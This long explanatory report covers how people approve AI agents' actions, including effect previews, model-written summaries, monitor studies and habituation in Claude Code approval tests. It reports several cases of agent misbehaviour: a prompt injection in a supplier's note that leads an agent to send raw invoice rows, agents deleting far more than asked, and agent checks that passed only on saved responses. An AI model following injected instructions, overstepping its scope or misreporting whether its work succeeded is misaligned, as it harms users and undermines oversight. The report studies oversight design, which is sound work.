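Restoring a checkpoint can itself cause damage. If the shop's owner discovers the deletion at 15:00 and restores the whole database from a 9:00 copy, the shop loses six hours of new orders. It would be safer to copy back only the 9,230 accounts that the agent shouldn't have deleted, along with any orders deleted with them.

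A preview of the total would have helped Citibank more than a delay or an attempt to undo the payment. A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. Citibank found its error the next day, so holding the payment for ten minutes would probably have changed nothing. Its attempt to undo the payment depended on the lenders' cooperation and led to two years of litigation.

*Cordon* (2026) describes the general trade-off between checking early and checking late. An early check can block an effect before it does damage, while a later check can examine more of what the agent has done but may come too late to prevent an irreversible effect. Cordon places its check between these points by treating a whole task as one transaction. It tracks the task's local changes and pending effects, then allows or blocks them before anything irreversible happens. This is difficult if the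 agent needs an outside reply partway through. For example, an agent can't negotiate a price by email while the system is holding its first message.

### Testing whether effect previews help

In November 2026, it was still a hypothesis that effect previews help people who approve agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues proposed it for future research in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives some reason for doubt, as it reports that people who reviewed a detailed display of an agent's past steps missed small errors with a large impact.

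*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the hypothesis. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

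The researchers' interface displays a statement of the consequence directly above the buttons. In this scenario, the statement is that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The user's original restriction appears at the top of the screen, and the reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement.

Hossain and colleagues compared this interface with three others. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, assigned 20 to each interface and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

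| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

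Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last two interfaces contained the same facts, but only one stated the consequence, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of that statement. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower among reviewers who saw the consequence. But the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the statement may have made no difference. When the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

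The result is encouraging for effect previews, but the study tested only statements about where data had come from and where it would go, not row counts, saved plans or simulated balances. Half of the requests were unsafe, probably far more than most reviewers see at work, and people may pay less attention when almost every request is harmless.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In a separate test without reviewers, the software that tracks the data detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so reviewers would not see some of them. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a confident statement even when it is wrong, and propose a study with deliberately false or incomplete statements to test whether reviewers notice.

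## What a reviewer cannot check from a summary

Building an effect preview takes work, and many agents instead show the reviewer a one-sentence summary, such as "Clean up old log files". The summary is quick to read, but the reviewer can't tell from it which files the agent will delete. How far the reviewer can rely on the summary depends partly on whether fixed code or a model wrote it.

### Who writes the summary

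Fixed code can compute a summary from the action itself. For example, a template for the payment tool could turn every call into "Pay" followed by the payee and the amount. If the template left out something important, such as the date, it would do so for every payment, so a developer could find the fault in testing and fix it once.

In other agents, the model that proposes an action also writes the summary, so the reviewer is relying on the model's own account of the action. That account may well be accurate, but the reviewer cannot check it without seeing the action itself.

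The code editor Cursor uses summaries of this kind as titles for shell commands in its chat window, for example "Run local test suite". In *Inconsistent Hook Payload*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a reply on behalf of Cursor's team confirms that the title is the shell tool's "description". The model writes both the description and the command, since both are inputs to the tool.

The user who started the thread noticed that hooks receive the command, the folder and the time limit, but not the description. A firm that wanted a hook to compare each title with its command would have to find the title in the conversation's transcript or in a database on the user's disk. Cursor's team accepted the omission as a fault but gave no date for a fix. One advantage of the omission is that a misleading title can't influence a hook that decides whether to block a command.

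An honest model can still write a wrong summary. In the online shop example from the previous section, the agent's command left out the condition limiting the deletion to closed accounts. If the model had also written a summary, it would probably have been "Delete closed accounts unused for two years", because that was the request it was trying to fulfil. The owner would have read about a condition that the command didn't contain.

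A false assumption can cause the same error in both the command and the summary. If the model wrongly assumes that a folder contains only logs, it might write a command that empties the folder and describe this as deleting logs. Asking the same model to check its summary may not help, because it may repeat the assumption.

How the harness asks for a summary also affects what the model writes. ConnectOnion's *An Action Is Not a Reason* describes an agent that was checking whether a machine was ready for release. An early version of the interface had a "reason" field above each tool call, which the model filled with a long sentence about needing to inspect the operating system because the user had asked it to verify release readiness. The developers concluded that this text presented "a generated account of motivation as though it were an observable fact". They renamed the field "summary" and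 asked for a short action phrase, and the model wrote "Check the operating system". When a call has no summary, the interface uses a label that fixed code derives from the tool's name.

### One summary, many actions

Different actions can have the same summary, and a reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell which one is proposed. Approving it therefore accepts every action with that summary, so the reviewer should approve only if they would accept all of them, including the worst one.

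Suppose an agent on a shop's server proposes to "Clean up old log files". Each of these commands fits the summary:

| Command | What it deletes |
| :- | :- |
| `find /srv/shop/logs -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete` | The shop website's log files that haven't changed for more than 30 days |
| `find /srv -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete` | The same for every program under `/srv`, including payment records that the firm has to keep |
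| `find / -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete` | The same for the whole machine, including files that a rarely used database needs to recover after a crash |

The summary is true of all three commands, since each deletes old files whose names end in ".log". The commands differ only in the folder where the search starts. A reviewer who approves the summary with the first command in mind has also approved the third.

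Suppose that agents nearly always propose the narrow command, so that of 100 requests with the same summary, 98 are narrow and two cover the whole machine. A reviewer who sees the same sentence each time has no reason to answer differently, so they will either approve all 100 or reject all 100. Approving them one by one has the same result as a rule that allows every action that fits the sentence.

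There are far more possible 200-character commands than 30-character summaries, so some commands must share a summary, however well the summaries are worded. A shared summary does no harm if the reviewer would give the same answer to every command it describes. Let *d*(*a*) be the answer a reviewer would give if they knew everything relevant about the action *a*. A summary contains enough for this reviewer if *S*(*a*) = *S*(*b*) always implies *d*(*a*) = *d*(*b*). In the example, adding the folder and the number of files would be enough for most owners, because the exact file names would rarely change their answer. An accountant responsible for the payment records might need more.

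The argument so far assumes that *S* is a fixed function. When a model writes the summary, the same command can get different summaries, and nothing forces a summary to match its command. A reviewer who approves *s* then accepts every action the model might have summarized as *s*, including those it would describe wrongly, and nobody can list these actions. "Delete 212 files in /srv/shop/logs" therefore rules out the other two commands if code computed it from the action, but not if the model wrote it.

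### Evidence from outside the summary

A summary can be true and still leave something out. "Send the report to the auditor" is true even if the email also blind-copies someone else. If the reviewer asks the agent whether it left anything out, the answer is another claim the reviewer would have to check. The reviewer needs to see the complete call as the harness received it, or a list of its effects computed by code.

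If the action runs a script, the summary often repeats the script's name. A script called `cleanup-logs.sh` may once have only cleaned up logs, but a colleague could have added a line last month that also clears a folder of uploads. Cursor's "Run local test suite" has the same weakness. The command in the forum thread was `bun test`, which runs whatever test files the project contains, and one of them could empty a real database if someone had entered the wrong address in it. To find out what a script will do, someone has to read it and the files it loads, or run it in a sandbox and record what it changes.

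A summary can also give a fact as the reason for an action, as in "Refund €40 because the order arrived 12 days late". The agent may have copied the delay from the customer's complaint. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests agents with traps of this kind in a simulated online shop. Some customers' tickets contain false claims, and the shop's documents include an outdated refund policy as well as the current one. To check the €40 refund, a reviewer would need the delivery record to see how late the order was and the current policy to see what the customer should get.

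A summary of one step can't show that several steps are harmless together. Suppose an agent asks to copy a customer list into a shared folder so that a colleague can use it. An hour later it asks to create a public link to the folder so that a supplier can download a price list. Either request is reasonable on its own, but together they publish the customer list. The reviewer needs a record of the earlier steps, particularly where the data came from and who can now open it. The same kind of evidence was needed for the raw invoice rows in the study by Hossain and colleagues, described in the previous section.

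Finally, a correct summary doesn't show that the action serves the user's aim. Deleting old logs makes sense if the user wants to free disk space, but not if they want to find out why the disk keeps filling up, because the logs may contain the answer. If the original request doesn't make the aim clear, only the user can clarify it.

### Checking finished work against its record

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether reviewers find more mistakes when they can compare an agent's work with an organised record of its steps. Both mainly concern work the agent has already finished.

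Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested 20 people who used AI agents at least once a week. Each participant watched recorded runs and judged whether the agent had completed its task. In the chat view, they could see the request, the progress list, the agent's final answer and the files or messages it had produced. The workflow view added a diagram of the agent's steps, and participants could open each step to see its input and output.

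Participants judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the workflow view and 7 of 23 with the chat view, a statistically significant difference. The benefit varied with the type of error:

| Error in the run | Correct with chat | Correct with workflow |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The user's prompt swapped the articles for a Slack channel with those for a spreadsheet | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt forgot to ask for a third list of books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
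| The agent saved old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a job candidate's fictional location as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The diagram helped most when an error changed the structure of the task. For example, one participant noticed that it was missing a third branch for the third list of books. The diagram helped least with the fictional location, because that error was a false fact inside a correctly arranged step.

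Participants who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them had seen three CVs in the folder and three entries in the final sheet, "so I assumed it worked". Participants who cross-checked sources, for example by comparing the prompt with the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. But participants chose for themselves whether to cross-check, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

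Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show how often the workflow view would lead people to reject correct work. The diagram was also partly a model-written summary. Software matched the recorded tool calls to a list of permitted operations, and a language model arranged the matched operations into a workflow. The list prevented the model from adding operations that had no basis in the record, but the model still determined how to connect them.

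Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight language models as monitors, meaning models that look for decisions a user ought to check. The tests came from software engineering and had three parts, with 100 examples in each:

- In the first part, the researchers deleted requirements from a description of a program. The monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the shortened description no longer specified.
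- In the second, they changed how a program worked in ways its existing tests didn't detect, such as scoring answers by similar meaning when the description required an exact match.
- The third used real sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did. The monitor saw only the record from before the objection and had to find the decision that caused it.

Each monitor worked once from the original material and once from an "evidence graph". Fixed code builds this graph by grouping related pieces of the record, such as a user's demand, the agent's action and its response. Each piece keeps its original text and a reference to its source, so the monitor can trace a statement back to the record.

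In the third part, the graph helped all eight monitors find relevant evidence. They identified at least one of the correct pieces in 34% to 55% of sessions with the original record, depending on the model, and in 37% to 61% with the graph. However, one model described the decision slightly less accurately with the graph. Even with the graph, the best monitors found none of the correct pieces in 39 of the 100 sessions.

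Sun and colleagues also added the graph to a review system for Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent's checks of a connection to an outside service had passed only because they reused saved responses. With the review system, Codex found that the record contained no live request and told the user that the connection was still unverified. Without it, Codex didn't disclose the main problem in any of the five tasks. Five selected cases are enough to show that the method is usable, but not to estimate how often it works. None of the monitors in the larger tests were human.

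Before an action runs, the reviewer has no output to inspect, so they can't use the most common method in the study by Wu and colleagues. They can still compare the user's request with the proposed steps, which would have revealed the missing list of books before the agent saved anything. Code can also attach sources to a preview, for example by linking "12 days late" to the delivery record. One of the five Codex tasks involved this kind of early check. A plan mentioned two measures of success without ranking them, so Codex asked which took priority, and the user chose one.

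### Deciding before an irreversible step

After a task ends, a reviewer may know that something went wrong and only need to find the cause. A person who approves an action has to judge it without knowing how the task will end. Canale and Soulis compared these two situations, again with language models as the reviewers.

The agents in the simulated shop answered customers' complaints, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. In the live test, a supervising model saw the run so far and the pending action before every refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task was complete. It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, and nobody told the supervisor which were which.

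To score a replacement, the researchers restored the shop to its state just before the pending action, ran the replacement and let the original agent continue. They did this five times, then did the same with the agent's own action. They subtracted the success rate of the agent's own action from that of the replacement because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help.

Each of the five supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and made between one and eight unnecessary interventions on the 25 successful runs. They were much less successful at choosing when to step in and what to substitute. On the failing runs, the best supervisor raised the success rate by 45.5 percentage points and the worst by 30.6, and many of these runs still failed.

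The worst live supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, was among the best when the researchers showed it the whole run and told it that the agent had failed. In that test, it raised the success rate by 45.2 points, about 14.5 more than in the live test. Its live interventions tended to come early. In 81% of them, it had the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action, and the agent could then repeat its original mistake. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tests.

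Which step a reviewer changes can greatly affect whether the agent succeeds. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine of the 13 models that later reviewed the run replaced this email, and after each replacement the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five attempts. With its original refund, it had succeeded in three of five.

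The test used a single simulated business, and the agents that failed were all small models. Most of the successful runs came from one stronger agent, so supervisors might have recognised its style, but Canale and Soulis got the same ranking of supervisors after removing its runs. The supervisors also had the full record, which a person approving a one-line summary lacks. The test therefore can't show how well people would do, but it is a reason not to assume that a display that helps people find errors after an action will help them as much before one.

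### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its guidance on how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models should use judgement in unforeseen situations "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Honesty in the revised Spec includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model that follows this shouldn't write a summary that describes a deletion across the whole machine as a small clean-up, or presents a guess about a folder's contents as a fact.

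The Spec also has a principle on controlling and communicating side effects. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision gives clearer guidance on authorisation under this principle and explicitly states that models should support human oversight and correction.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes some of the Spec's examples that concern approval. In one, the model should propose limits to the user before booking a business trip to London, such as a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It must then keep to them even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. In another, a user wants the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed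 and ask whether the user will pay.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples for having "overdetermined answers", which give little help with difficult cases. A model clearly shouldn't invent a death, but deciding how many side effects to include in a one-line summary is harder, because listing every minor effect makes the important one easier to miss.

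OpenAI's developer guide to GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, suggests instructions that tell the model to state its assumptions and to check with the user before irreversible or destructive actions, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. Summaries of long tasks often keep abbreviations from the model's own reasoning, so the guide also suggests asking for text that someone who hasn't followed the task can understand.

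Anthropic guides its Claude models with a document called a constitution, whose opening summary asks them to be honest and to avoid "undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". An approval request is one such mechanism, and a summary that hid an important effect would undermine it.

These documents set aims, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec. Even a model that followed the documents perfectly could describe the wrong accounts, because honesty doesn't prevent mistakes. The guidance makes good summaries more likely, but a reviewer still can't tell from a one-sentence summary whether it is good.

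### The case for summaries

Few people could read the full record if they were shown it instead of a summary. The failed runs in the simulated shop averaged 66 steps and about 14,000 tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. The supervisor had to make about 17 decisions per run. A person who reread the record each time would take longer than doing the work themselves.

Software can also miss evidence in long records. Three of the monitors that Sun and colleagues tested found relevant evidence in the original record in an average of 66.7% of sessions for the shortest third of inputs, but only 42.2% for the longest third. People may stop reading long records. One participant in the study by Wu and colleagues skipped the final spreadsheet because it had so many entries.

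A model-written summary also includes what the model was trying to do, which the exact action does not show. Someone who sees only `find / -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete` may not know whether the agent meant to search the whole machine. If the summary next to it reads "Clean up the shop's old logs", the mismatch is a reason to stop. The summary has to appear beside the action for the reviewer to compare them.

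### Testing a layered preview

A layered preview shows a short summary and the fields most likely to change the reviewer's answer, and lets the reviewer open the full action in one step. ConnectOnion's activity log is similar. It shows the summary, status and duration, and the reader can expand a row to see the tool's name, arguments and raw result. That works for a log, but an approval request should also show the decisive arguments without a click.

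For the log files, the preview could look like this:

```
Delete 212 files in /srv/shop/logs and its subfolders
Last changed: more than 30 days ago
Your request: "Free some space on the server"
Agent's description: "Clean up old log files"
[Show full command]  [Show all 212 files]
```

Code computes the first two lines and copies the third from the user's message. The agent's description has its own label, so the reviewer knows who wrote it. For the command that searches the whole machine, the first line might read "Delete 3,655 files anywhere on this machine". The three commands that shared one summary now have different previews, and the reviewer can tell them apart without understanding `find`.

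The preview is less useful when code can't compute the fields the reviewer most needs to make a decision. If the agent proposes to run `cleanup-logs.sh` and the script has no dry run, the harness can't determine how many files it will delete. The first line should read "Runs a script; effects unknown", and the reviewer should be able to open the script in one step. Showing the agent's description there instead would make the agent's claim look like a computed fact.

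Other gaps need separate fields in the preview. A refund preview can link the stated delay to the delivery record. A preview of the public link to the shared folder can show that the folder contains a customer list from an earlier step, provided the harness tracks where data goes. The user's request helps the reviewer judge the action's aim, but only if the reviewer knows what the user meant.

No study described here tested this exact layout, but two offer some indirect evidence for its parts. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the exact arguments as well as a short description. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants opened the workflow in all 23 sessions where it was available, so people sometimes use a deeper layer. However, they knew that they had to judge the work, and they still got 8 of the 23 wrong. The next section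 covers how often people would open it during a normal working day.

The hardest part is choosing the decisive fields in advance. The model shouldn't choose them for each request, because it could leave out the one that mattered. A developer can choose them for each tool by asking which differences would change a reviewer's answer, then revise the list with experience. If the shop's accountant approves the wider deletion and later says she would have refused had she known about the payment records, the preview needs a line for records the firm has to keep.

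## How carefully people read approval requests

A layered preview helps only a reviewer who reads it. Researchers can measure how carefully people read requests by planting one that nobody should approve and counting how many people approve it. In a test of this kind that Anthropic published in August 2026, 910 of the 1,053 people approved the planted request.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

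The test was part of Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since 14 August, new sessions of the programming agent on most paid plans for individuals and teams have started in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic had spent several months checking whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

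A research vendor recruited professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its usual text, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

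The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
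| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 143 commands, six of which the classifier missed. The classifier caught 937, 800 of which the testers missed. Both counts leave 137 commands that both caught, so the published figures are consistent. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers had been equally likely to catch any command, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. They caught six, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

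Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation, the decline in attention to a repeated prompt, would produce this pattern. But people who approve everything quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so careless testers could be more common among those who saw the dangerous command late. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to plant the command. Choosing the moment at random and having every tester answer the same number of prompts would separate the two explanations.

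About five in six testers approved the command even early in the session, so getting used to the requests during the session can't explain the whole result. They may have brought the habit of approving from other work, or seen no reason to worry about files that weren't theirs.

### How far the 13.6% applies

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was promoting the classifier. In the same article, it tells customers that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It doesn't list the commands in its account of the experiment, so outsiders can't judge whether they were of a kind the classifier handles well. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless requests, which matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

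The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer who could lose a week's work might look harder at a deletion. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

Each tester also saw only one planted command. This makes the test more realistic, since dangerous requests are rare, but it can measure only how carefully the group reads requests, not how carefully each tester does. A tester who missed the command may have been careless all day or may have looked away once.

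These points make the exact percentage very uncertain, but the direction less so, because only a very large error could reverse a difference of 800 to six. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but also points out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the commands.

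People can do much better when judging requests is their only task. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, described earlier, even the volunteers with the least information rejected 45% of unsafe requests. Anthropic's testers also had to write code. The two groups judged different requests, too, so the exact gap between their results is not very informative.

Researchers found similar results before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues recount that in 2010 Böhme and Köpsell found that people accepted consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. In 2012 Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to the permissions listed when they installed an app, and few understood them. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that how well a security warning works depends strongly on its design. In 2015 Anderson and colleagues used brain scans to show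 that people habituate less to warnings whose appearance changes. Varying the layout of a preview could slow reviewers, however, because they can check a payee or an amount faster if it is always in the same place. A designer could keep the fields where they are and change the surrounding frame only for unusual requests.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for example, scored 7 for severity. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4%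 of those in auto mode.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. For example, if there were 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, and six in each group caused serious harm, the two modes would be equally safe. But if the pipeline flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind there were or how many the pipeline flagged.

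Users had also chosen the mode themselves, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Some may have kept manual approval because their work was risky. And if the grading model has the same blind spots as the classifier, it would overlook some of the harm the classifier let through. The comparison fits the experiment's result, but on its own it would be weak evidence.

### Why people reject plans more often than actions

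Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. Neither figure alone is enough to tell whether people read the requests. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, and Anthropic concedes that most requests probably are safe. The planted command is better evidence because there was a right answer.

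Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic concludes that they look at plans more critically than at other requests. If that is right, a developer who wants the same scrutiny for other requests needs to know what causes it.

One possibility is that plans describe steps in ordinary language, so users can compare them with what they wanted. Many users can't do this with a shell command. Another possibility is that plans are rarer, since a user may see one plan at the start of a task and then dozens of requests for single actions.

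A plan also gives users more to object to. If users object to 3% of single actions, and a plan consists of 16 choices that they judge independently at the same rate, they would object to at least one choice in about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>). They could therefore reject that many plans without reading any step more carefully than they read a command. They may also reject a plan because they want a different approach, which is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step.

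An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

- To test content, researchers could give everyone the same number of requests but show some people raw commands and others a description of the effects.
- To test frequency, they could keep the wording the same and vary how many harmless requests come before the one that matters.
- To deal with the extra choices in a plan, they could put the same known error in a plan and in a single request, and count only the people who object to that error.

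The study by Hossain and colleagues comes close to the test of content, and its results favour giving people more facts. But volunteers with the fullest information rated their workload at 43 or 44 out of 100, compared with 27 for those who saw only the short description. Someone who answers a hundred requests a day may not be willing to put that much effort into each.

### Users who stop the prompts

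Many people have arranged not to see requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. It is unclear from the article whether these two percentages are of all active users or only those with rules.

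62% of users have at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the requests that still reach a person.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, with some reports in both groups. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often people turn off the prompts without any damage.

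Repeated approval is also easy to mistake for trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. An agent's designer who saw a user approve the same kind of action 20 times and offered to stop asking might be responding to the user's fatigue.

### What 203 developers report about their own habits

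In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents, recruited in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and a paid research platform. Of the respondents, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

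Developers who read their agents' code carefully often didn't review actions as closely. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved some type of action without close review. Among the rest, 65 of 97 (67%) did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers can return to finished code at any time, but approving a command means predicting what it will do while in the middle of other work.

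One habit did go with more care. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to wave through four types of action:

- reading passwords and other sensitive files
- opening personal or confidential data
- changing deployment, database or other production settings
- running destructive commands or commands with special privileges

Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, which would favour effect previews. But people who read diffs may simply be more careful in general. The researchers also tested 76 combinations of review habit and action type, and only six showed a clear association. One of the six was in the opposite direction, with developers who consulted documentation approving access to sensitive files more freely.

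Developers who knew about the risks tended to review requests less closely. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of any. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Careless approval could also be the cause, if it leads to incidents that people then know about. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported less close review for six of the seven types of action.

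These findings are self-reported and don't show cause and effect. Developers may misremember their habits or understand "close review" differently. The survey also couldn't separate careless approvals from reasonable ones, such as approving a familiar, harmless command after a glance. Some developers may rely on watching the agent instead, as 57% said they follow its output and step in when needed. Only 20% said they keep logs of agents' actions or audit them, so most would have no record to check afterwards.

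Wu and colleagues do not establish whether developers read less closely as requests accumulate in a session. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that they do, though the doubt about when the dangerous command appeared weakens this evidence.

### Asking less often

The obvious response to careless reading is to send people fewer requests. Commands inside a sandbox can run without a prompt, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Protection then depends on how well the sandbox is configured, and the figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

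*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence on how carefully people read approval requests. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 11 actions that the day's tasks required and seven that went further than the user had asked, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

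One group answered an approval request for every action. For a second group, a model had already allowed eight of the required actions and sent the remaining ten actions, including all seven extra ones, to the user. The third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Extra actions approved when asked | Extra actions that ran | Average time |
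| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 40% | 40% | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the user | 10.0 | 46% | 46% | 120 seconds |
| The user's rules first, then the user | 10.9 | 67% | 60% | 129 seconds |

People didn't review requests more closely when they received fewer of them. In the second group, seven out of ten requests were for something the user hadn't asked for, and people still approved almost half of them. In the third group, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the extra actions they saw. Writing the rules also took time, so this group didn't reliably save any overall.

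Some of the approvals may have been sincere. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller might well want. Assignment to the groups also wasn't entirely random, because Yan put the last recruits in the third group to even out the numbers. A session of 18 simple requests, with no real money or data at stake, is too short to tire anyone out. The study gives no reason to expect a benefit from cutting 18 requests to ten, but cutting 200 to ten might still help.

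### Approving the plan instead of each step

Some agents ask for approval of a plan and then carry out its steps without further requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* names the programming agent Devin as an example. The 39% rejection rate shows that people object to plans, but nobody has shown that they notice dangerous steps more often in a plan than in separate requests.

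Plans leave out details the agent hasn't found yet, such as the amount on an invoice, and the agent may depart from the plan when something goes wrong. But developers tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

Plan approval therefore works best for checking the aim and the method, with a separate request for any step that can't be undone. For the payment to Sam Ortega, the user could approve the plan once and still see the final payee and amount before the money is sent. If the harness asks only about such steps, second requests will be rare.

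### Grading requests by risk

Wu and colleagues propose running low-risk actions automatically, requiring approval for risky ones, and blocking some entirely. In the survey of approval methods in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, screening by risk was the only method expected to combine few prompts with strong protection. It was also the only one that no product had adopted as of May 2026.

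In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and missed 17% of dangerous ones. If an agent made 1,000 calls and ten were dangerous, at those rates the classifier would flag about eight of the dangerous calls and four of the harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the flagged calls would get about 12 requests instead of 1,000, and two thirds of them should be refused. The other two dangerous calls would run without anyone seeing them.

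We don't yet know whether people would read those 12 requests carefully. The second group in Yan's study had a similar mixture of requests and approved almost half of the extra actions. But the prompts used the same neutral descriptions as in the other groups and didn't indicate that a model had passed these actions on for a decision. Prompts that gave the reason for asking, such as "This deletes files you didn't mention", might work better, and researchers could test them in the same simulation.

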